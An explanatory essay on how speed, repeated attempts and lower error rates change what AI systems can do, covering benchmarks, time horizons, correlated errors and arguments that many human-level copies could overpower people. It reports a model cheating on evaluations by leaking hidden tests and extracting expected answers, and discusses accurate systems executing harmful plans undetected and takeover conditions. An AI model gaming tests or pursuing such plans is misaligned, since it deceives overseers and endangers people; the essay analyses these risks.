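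No company could replace all its copies of a model with a single copy that works as fast as all of them combined. OpenAI's 10^13 tokens a day amount to about 116 million a second, but a single copy cannot write anywhere near that fast, because it has to finish each token before it starts the next.

Whether more copies or faster copies would help more depends on the job. The Tsinghua team found that running independent tasks in parallel made its system 4.2 times faster. But the longest chain of results in its proof had 458 levels, each resting on the one before. If each level took an hour to prove and could not start until the previous one was finished, the chain would take 19 days no matter how many copies the team ran, and only faster copies could shorten it.

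## Can speed make up for limited ability?

A faster system finishes the same jobs sooner, but it is less clear whether it can also do jobs it couldn't do at its old speed. If it can, then system B, which is defined as having the same ability as system A, will in practice succeed at things that A can't.

### The fast mind and the fast dog

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of mind that would greatly outperform people. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes them roughly as follows:

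- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people do work that other animals can't.

A vastly faster version of B would be a speed superintelligence, and millions of cooperating copies would be closer to a collective superintelligence. The summary suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can by doing each member's share in turn. The reverse is not true, because extra copies may not finish a single task any sooner.

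Bostrom also argues that each kind could eventually develop the technology to create the others. A fast mind of ordinary quality, for example, could spend its extra years designing a better one.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and thought that strong superhumanity would need more than speed. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

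Vinge thought that even "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, would be hard to contain. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could talk them into doing something that let him escape. Thinking faster doesn't make the prisoner cleverer, and he would lose his advantage if the captors sped up too, because speed matters only relative to something else, such as an opponent or a deadline.

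The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objects in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that calculators have been very fast for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He adds that thinking faster does not make someone physically faster. A person who could compute statistics about every name in a phone book would still have to turn the pages at the usual pace. Wilks grants that speed can be valuable in some jobs, such as share trading, where it has made fortunes. He also attributes the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* largely to its pressing the button without a human's delay. But he doubts that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be a great success.

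A calculator shows that speed alone is not enough, since it does arithmetic much faster than a person but can do little else. Bostrom's fast mind is different because it can already do everything a person can. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a harder case. The dog already has a mind, but even a thousand years of thought may not give it a human insight. More speed could help only if the dog has some chance of such an insight, however small.

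### How extra attempts add up

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and a reliable test shows whether each answer is right. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if p is the chance of success per attempt and k is the number of independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

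If A has time for one attempt before a deadline and B has time for 100, A will probably fail and B will almost certainly succeed, even though each of B's attempts is no more likely to succeed than A's. B will look far more able to anyone who sees only the results.

If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero, more attempts will not help. This is probably true of a dog attempting a crossword. A tiny p is not much better. If p is one in a million, 100 attempts give a 0.01% chance of success, and the system would need about 700,000 attempts to have an even chance.

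An average success rate can also include many problems that the model never solves. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n overestimates the chance of success within n attempts when p is an average over problems of varying difficulty. For example, a model might solve half of its problems 10% of the time and the other half never, which averages 5%. After 100 attempts at each problem, it will have solved about 50% of them, not the 99.4% that the formula gives.

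Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 500 real software problems to fix. It fixed 67.0% of them in one attempt. When it made eight attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 79.0% of the problems, and 16 attempts raised this to just 79.2%. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, eight attempts would have been enough for more than 99.9%. The model apparently had almost no chance of fixing most of the problems still unsolved after 16 attempts.

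Still, the extra attempts let a weak model match a stronger one's score. A system that compared the eight attempts and picked one, without seeing the hidden tests, got 76.4% right, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both cost roughly a dollar a problem, though Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that they did not measure the two costs under the same conditions.

### Recognising the right answer

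Extra attempts are much less useful without a way to pick out the right one. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a very small model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The right answer was among the 256 for 88% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer by vote found it for only 45%. The vote had settled after about 64 attempts. Where the most common answer was wrong, further attempts only made it more certain to win.

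The check doesn't have to be perfect. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that if a comparison picks the better of two answers even slightly more often than chance, enough independent comparisons will make the choice reliable. But repetition doesn't help if every comparison misses the same fault.

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The models could usually test their work on sample cases, but the researchers scored it on hidden ones. Picking the attempt that did best on the sample cases improved the score about half as much as picking the one that did best on the hidden cases. In the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every sample check but scored zero on the hidden cases. Telling the models to check more carefully did not help, probably because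 their extra checks tested the same things as the sample cases.

Programming contests have much better checks, so extra attempts are more useful there. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a small model that at first scored 130 points on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Further training raised its score to 291. Letting the model write, test and improve many solutions raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal line of 438.3. The extra attempts added slightly more points than the further training did. At the 2026 contest, a system built on a larger model scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same time limits as the contestants. The best contestant scored 498.27.

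### Thinking for longer

A fast system can also use its time to think longer about a single answer. According to DeepSeek figures reported in *Exstill* (2026), increasing the reasoning effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 raised its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

Much of this extra text seems to achieve nothing. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how six open models' accuracy changed as they reasoned. On average, about 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and most of the later steps didn't change it.

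Extra reasoning can improve accuracy on hard problems, even though long chains of reasoning are wrong more often than short ones. Models tend to finish easy problems early, so the chains that are still running are mostly about hard problems. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separated the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of problem difficulty. Among chains that continued from about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for one small model and by 20 for a larger one.

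Knowing when to think is a skill. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive spatial puzzles and found that more reasoning effort helped only some of them. The stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hard puzzles without thinking more overall, while the weaker ones spent almost as long on the easy puzzles as on the hard ones.

Extra time helps AI agents in some cases but not others. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested agents on circuit design and found that five combinations of model and software gained 14 to 20 percentage points when their time limit rose from two hours to six. But when the researchers lowered one model's reasoning effort to medium or below, the four extra hours did not improve its results. At the lowest setting, in every run that was still unsuccessful after six hours, the model had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

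Cole and colleagues ran six models on their engineering tasks, which have time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and also ran them at shorter limits, down to 1/128 of that time. All six scored higher with more time. Each doubling added about five points for the two OpenAI models, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained only about 11 points over all seven doublings. With the full time, it scored 12.4%, which is less than the 14.7% that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored with 1/32 of the time.

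This is the best available evidence for Vinge's view of the dog, but the test is imperfect because DeepSeek used only about half of its time. A faster DeepSeek might have stopped sooner. Claude Opus 5.5's score also depended on how much time it was told it had. It scored 14.3 points higher when given eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, even though most of its eight-hour runs finished within four.

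### Two hours, 32 hours and two weeks

People seem to use long periods differently from AI agents. The best-known evidence comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Agents led human experts at two hours but trailed them at 32. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* dates the benchmark to 2024.

The experts' lead in the 32-hour comparison is no guide to current systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's logs to count how many runs on these tasks succeeded. The rate was 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 9% for the later of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but 38% for GPT-5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. By early 2026, the best models had also nearly exhausted METR's newer and longer set of tasks, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). These figures do not come from a repeat of the 32-hour comparison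 with people.

AI agents can now win contests that last a full working day. The blog post *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, November 2026) reports that an agent based on Claude Code came first in ISUCON, a Japanese contest to make a web service run faster. The agent worked for eight hours without human help, against teams that also used AI. But its owner had spent more than three months preparing the software around it, so the win was partly the result of slow human work.

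The old pattern may still hold over several days. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied programming contests that last 10 to 14 days and have no perfect answer, so contestants can keep improving their scores. They compared progress with what a system would gain by starting over each time and keeping its best attempt.

If ten independent attempts compete with one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins with odds of 10 to 1. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, those odds correspond to a 400-point lead. The baseline for repeated fresh attempts is therefore a gain of 400 points for every tenfold increase in work. A system that gains more than this is building on its earlier attempts, and one that gains less would do better to start again.

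On 14 problems from four benchmarks, several of the agents beat the baseline at first, but all four agents were below it at the largest budgets. The leading human contestants showed the opposite pattern and gained more from each doubling of their time. In the one contest where Liu and colleagues could compare agents and people by elapsed time, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off within their runs, which the researchers rated for up to 72 hours. The ten best people kept improving and eventually overtook them.

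Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people, unlike agents, learn from a problem as they work on it. They may well be right, but the comparison somewhat favours people. The ten contestants were the best of a large field, and choosing people by their final results tends to select those who improved late. The agents were also older models than those Cole and colleagues tested.

Restarting the agents at the right moment can get around their stalling. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues gave Kimi K2.7 a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. Splitting it between three runs beat a single long run by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of the time, but splitting it between ten did worse than the single run. Cole and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 5.7 points higher with one full-length run than with the better of two half-length runs, picked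 by their results on the sample cases. The best run length probably depends on both the model and the task, and a fast system that never restarts may waste much of its speed.

### Tasks where speed amounts to ability

Greater speed effectively makes a system more able when the system has some chance of success on each attempt, can easily recognise success, and loses little by failing. Proving theorems with a proof checker, tuning a program to run faster and solving contest problems all fit these conditions well. Speed has the same effect in any race that only the first to finish can win, as Watson's fast buzzing on Jeopardy! showed.

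Speed helps less when testing is slow. Suppose a person needs an hour to think of a design, a system needs a minute, and each design has a 5% chance of working. If testing is instant, the person can try 8 designs in an eight-hour day and the system 480, so the person has a 34% chance of success and the system is almost certain to succeed. If each test takes half an hour and only one can run at a time, the person can try 5 designs and the system 15, which is only three times as many even though the system thinks 60 times faster. Their chances of success are then 23% and 54%.

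*AutoDataBench* (2026) describes agents that had to write test problems of the right difficulty for another model. They could find out how hard a draft was only by running that model on it. One agent did better with three hours than with 45 minutes, mainly because it could run more of these trials. If the agent had thought faster, it would still have had to wait for the trials to finish.

There is often no quick way to check the results of open-ended research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents on research problems from 15 papers and found no sign that longer runs produced better work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then never changed its approach, though it had 110 hours left. Both studies are small. Even if the agents were just poor at using their time, extra speed would not have helped them much.

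Speed also adds little when a system gets only one or a few attempts. Wilks's diplomat can't redo a meeting after insulting a foreign minister. A bank that locks an account after three wrong passwords gives a fast guesser the same three guesses as a slow one. A system's error rate matters more than its speed in these tasks because it can't keep trying until it succeeds.

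## What changes when a system makes fewer mistakes?

System B is faster than system A and makes fewer mistakes. The difference between an error rate of one in a hundred and one in a thousand hardly matters on a single step, but over a long job it can determine whether the system finishes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a job goes wrong with chance e, one wrong step ruins the whole job, and nobody repairs the damage. The chance of completing n steps is then:

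chance of success = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps it has an even chance of completing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Cutting a system's error rate to a tenth makes the longest job it can finish about ten times longer. This gain is easy to miss on a test of single steps, where going from 99% to 99.9% correct adds less than one percentage point. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of job a system can finish is still growing quickly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, takes its title from this contrast.

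Speed can make up for a high error rate only if the job is fairly short. A system that makes an error on 1% of steps and starts again after every failure needs about three attempts, on average, to complete 100 steps, but about 23,000 attempts to complete 1,000. With a 0.1% error rate, it needs about three attempts to complete 1,000 steps.

A system is much more likely to complete a long task if it can check each step as it goes. If it catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors before moving on, a 1% error rate effectively falls to about 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Axiom's agents used the proof checker Lean for this. A fast system has time for more checks, so it can trade speed for accuracy wherever a good check exists. But some errors can't be corrected afterward, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

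### Time horizons

Real jobs aren't divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to the skilled person's time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

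METR (2026) describes the calculation in a note on its modelling assumptions. Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

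*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model can complete it at a given success rate. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon had grown at almost the same pace but was four to six times shorter. The gap looks wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour.

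Much stronger models have come out since then, and METR's tasks are too short to measure them well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

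Even the figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduces the estimate from 12 hours to about seven.

A few failures on easy tasks can also have a large effect on the measured time horizons. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The fitted curve became steeper because the data no longer included occasional failures on tasks that should have been very easy. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that the 50% and 80% figures are not fully independent, since both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers.

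The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

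Horizons of different lengths are also hard to compare. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

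### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its success rate then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

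chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the same formula as the one for compounding errors, but with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculates that if horizons keep doubling every seven months, agents will reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%.

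The model fitted METR's early data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so under the model its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People's results did not fit the constant-rate model. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. Ord's essay gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%, which makes the gap even larger than Ord suggests. The gap may mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord notes that averaging people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

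Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a model that lets the failure rate change over the course of a task. It adds a number, κ, to the formula:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the failure rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people. In a later post, Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

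The choice of model matters most for very reliable work. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about the same as Opus 4.6's, the longest tasks an agent could do at each success rate would be:

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 hours | 49 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

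METR's estimate of a little over an hour at 80% is closer to the right-hand column. METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double the estimate, which would still be well below 3.9 hours. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR says that doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Do agents recover, or do tasks differ?

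A falling failure rate could mean that agents settle into a task and repair their early mistakes, or just that some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, 72% success at one hour would imply less than 4% at ten hours. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall, even though the rate within each task is constant.

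Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's, however precisely measured, cannot establish how the failure rate changes during a task. Any such curve is compatible with a failure rate that rises within every task. To find out, researchers have to record where each run goes wrong.

Zhao tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on long chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer fed into the next. The model attempted 100 chains eight times each. When a chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. The model also failed much more often in the second half of the longer chain than it would have at a constant error rate.

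A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect seems to come from prompt length, since a longer chain has a longer list of numbers to track. For these models, the error rate e rises with n, so the compounding formula overestimates the chance of success if e is measured on short tasks. These were small models doing one artificial task, and larger agents may behave differently.

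There is also some evidence that agents have learned to recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later one much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. The comparison doesn't show how many mistakes the later model repaired, but one wrong step need not ruin the job if an agent can notice that an approach isn't working and try another.

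### Reliability in real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks make agents look far more reliable than they are, because the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most work. An extrapolation of METR's results to September 2026 put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, meaning that it would complete tasks that take a person that long 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about nine minutes). When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41.

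Part of this gap may come from tasks that no agent could have completed. Naam also discusses this objection. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff hand to an agent are impossible, perhaps because the instructions leave out a password. Even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks, so its measured 80% horizon would be much shorter than its true one. The comparison also relies on extrapolated METR scores, because METR had not measured these models.

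Still, other evidence suggests that test scores overstate how well models do at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

A success rate also leaves out much of what people mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields such as safety-critical engineering to distinguish four aspects of it:

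- **Consistency:** whether the system behaves the same way on repeated runs.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes when conditions change, or fails abruptly.
- **Predictability:** whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how serious the consequences are when it does fail.

The paper argues that more capable systems are not automatically more reliable, so researchers need to measure reliability separately. Predictability is one example. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence in their answers, whether or not the answers were right. A system that is wrong 5% of the time but always sounds certain may do more damage than one that is wrong 10% of the time but can ask for help when it is unsure.

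The seriousness of errors can also matter more than their number. Suppose one office assistant books the wrong room once in every 100 actions, at a cost of $20. Another sends $50,000 to the wrong account once in every 10,000 actions. The second assistant makes a hundredth as many mistakes, but they cost an average of $5 per action, against 20 cents for the first.

### Are fewer mistakes safer?

A system that makes fewer mistakes will usually cause fewer accidents for the same amount of work. This large benefit is the main reason to expect system B to be safer than system A. But B also does more work. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes per task and does 100 times as many tasks, it makes ten times as many mistakes in total.

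Rarer mistakes also give people less warning that something is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of a system's steps, chosen at random, and catches every error in them. The reviewer has a 63% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate is 1%, but about a 10% chance if the rate is 0.1%. Finding no errors is some evidence that the error rate is low, but it is little guide to what the system will do in an unusual situation that was not in the sample.

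Accuracy is most clearly dangerous when a system is carrying out a harmful plan, whether its own or a criminal's. Suppose the plan takes 500 steps and any mistake makes it fail. System A, which makes a mistake on 1% of steps, would succeed 0.7% of the time. System B, which makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, would succeed 61% of the time. A would fail about 150 times for every success, and each failure might alert somebody. B would succeed more often than it failed, so people might not learn of the plan until it had already caused harm.

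A real plan would leave room for some mistakes and repairs, which would help A more than B. It would also face opponents who change their defences, and a low error rate on familiar steps may not carry over to new ones. But the advantage of accuracy is hard to remove altogether without making the system less useful, because a system that can reliably complete 500 steps of honest work can probably do the same for fraud.

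### Slips and wrong aims

Whether fewer mistakes make a system safer therefore depends partly on what kind of mistakes it makes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates failures caused by incoherence from failures caused by steady pursuit of the wrong aim. It uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an error that stays the same every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. If error is measured as the average squared error, it equals the bias squared plus the variance. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0, so its error is 4. A scale that reads two kilos heavy half the time and two kilos light the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 4, so its error is also 4. In the paper, "error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first scale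 and 100% for the second.

An AI failure that comes mostly from bias looks like misalignment, in which the system consistently pursues an objective its developers did not intend. A failure that comes mostly from variance looks more like an industrial accident. The paper's title refers to a 2023 theory by Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that no single goal explains what they do. In one artificial setting, the paper finds that variance becomes the main source of error as models get larger.

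If the same is true of future AI systems, their failures may look more like accidents than like plots. Incoherence would make it hard for a system to carry out a harmful plan with hundreds of steps, but it would also make the system risky to rely on for tasks such as running a power station.

There are two reasons to be careful about this conclusion. First, error-incoherence measures the share of a system's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. Variance could account for most of the error while the bias was still large enough to do harm. Second, an average over many ordinary tasks could miss a bias that appears only in rare situations, such as when a system has a chance to avoid being shut down.

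How developers reduce errors also affects which kind remains. Averaging 100 readings from the erratic scale cuts its mean squared error from 4 to about 0.04, but averaging 100 readings from the scale that always reads heavy leaves its mean squared error at 4. Similarly, taking a vote over many runs of a model reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If someone built system B by running A repeatedly and combining the answers, B would make fewer errors than A, but a larger share of them would be systematic.

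Not all bad behaviour is a mistake. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

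GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer, which a clumsier model would probably have failed to do. It carried out the steps accurately, but it pursued a high score instead of doing the task as intended. A lower error rate would make this kind of cheating more successful. Cheating also makes the model's ability harder to measure, because its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

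### When every copy makes the same mistake

Accuracy and consistency have different effects when many copies of a system are running. As with repeated attempts, an average success rate doesn't show whether there are tasks that no copy will ever complete. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

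According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian find the same tendency across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and a model from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, even though they have no publicly known connection. These shared mistakes occurred on about 22% of all the questions. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

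The paper also finds that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. This weakens the hope that better models will catch one another's mistakes, but faulty tests may explain part of the effect. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors of this sort.

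*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. The wrong options were often attractive, and a panel of law students might well have chosen some of them too.

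Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one copy check another's work. If each copy independently misses 1% of errors, the two together miss one in 10,000. If the checker instead misses half of the errors that the first copy misses, together they miss one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

The danger is greater when someone is looking for a weakness. Suppose 1,000 human clerks each have a 1% chance of approving a particular forged invoice. If a fraudster sends it to all of them, about ten will pay, and the others can raise the alarm. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model replace the clerks. The copies always treat the same invoice the same way, and one forgery design in 100 fools them all while the rest fool none. The average loss is the same, but the fraudster can try designs on a private copy of the model until one works, and then send it to all 1,000.

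## Could many fast systems of human ability overpower people?

Many warnings about AI concern superintelligence, but some writers argue that systems no smarter than people could also take control of the world if enough of them worked together.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky made this case on the blog Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagines an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that develops the first one will already have enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that development takes 10^30 calculations and that one copy needs 10^14 a second:

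10^30 calculations ÷ 10^14 calculations a second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The same computers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also find cheaper ways to run and earn money to rent more computers, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky argues that a hostile population of that size, with human skills, would threaten civilisation even if none of them were geniuses.

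Karnofsky's inputs, adapted from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, are rough. A tenfold error in either one could change the result to 30 million copies or 3 billion. But the scale no longer looks far-fetched, since the chips that Li and Bye count as due by 2027 would support agents that work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees.

The calculation does not require the copies to be fast or accurate. Each one could be system A, working at a person's pace. If the copies never rested, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

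The forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* adds speed to the argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) It suggests that many fast copies of a human-like mind, all with the same values, could develop weapons that kill everyone before they learned to make themselves more intelligent. One reader replied that this is no longer human-level AI, because the post assumes a mind that is faster than people in the way a computer is at arithmetic. The reader thought that machines might instead spend decades at human intelligence but a fiftieth of human speed. That now looks unlikely, because today's models are faster than people, but the reader was right to treat speed as a separate assumption.

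### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in a 2024 essay and again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The country consists of millions of copies of one model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. To convey the danger, Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world, able to take ten mental steps for every one that people take. He wrote in a later 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that such a country would probably exist within a year or two if AI kept improving at the same rate.

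Amodei makes each of his geniuses smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so they are not copies of system B. His scenario raises ability, numbers and speed together. If the geniuses had only ordinary human ability, 50 million of them thinking ten times as fast as people would do about as much work as 500 million ordinary people, which would be close to Karnofsky's scenario. Their greater ability matters most when Amodei discusses war. He compares a country without such AI to mice fighting humans, and that comparison depends on a difference in ability rather than numbers.

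A commenter on Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seems to expect 5 to 10 years of AIs that are only a bit smarter than the smartest people, though perhaps 100 times faster. The commenter expected AIs to become radically smarter and more numerous much sooner.

### What the copies would need

For human-level systems to overpower people, four things would have to be true:

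- There are many copies.
- The copies share an aim and pursue it together.
- They can get money, computers and other resources.
- People notice too late to stop them.

System A meets the first condition as soon as someone pays for enough computers.

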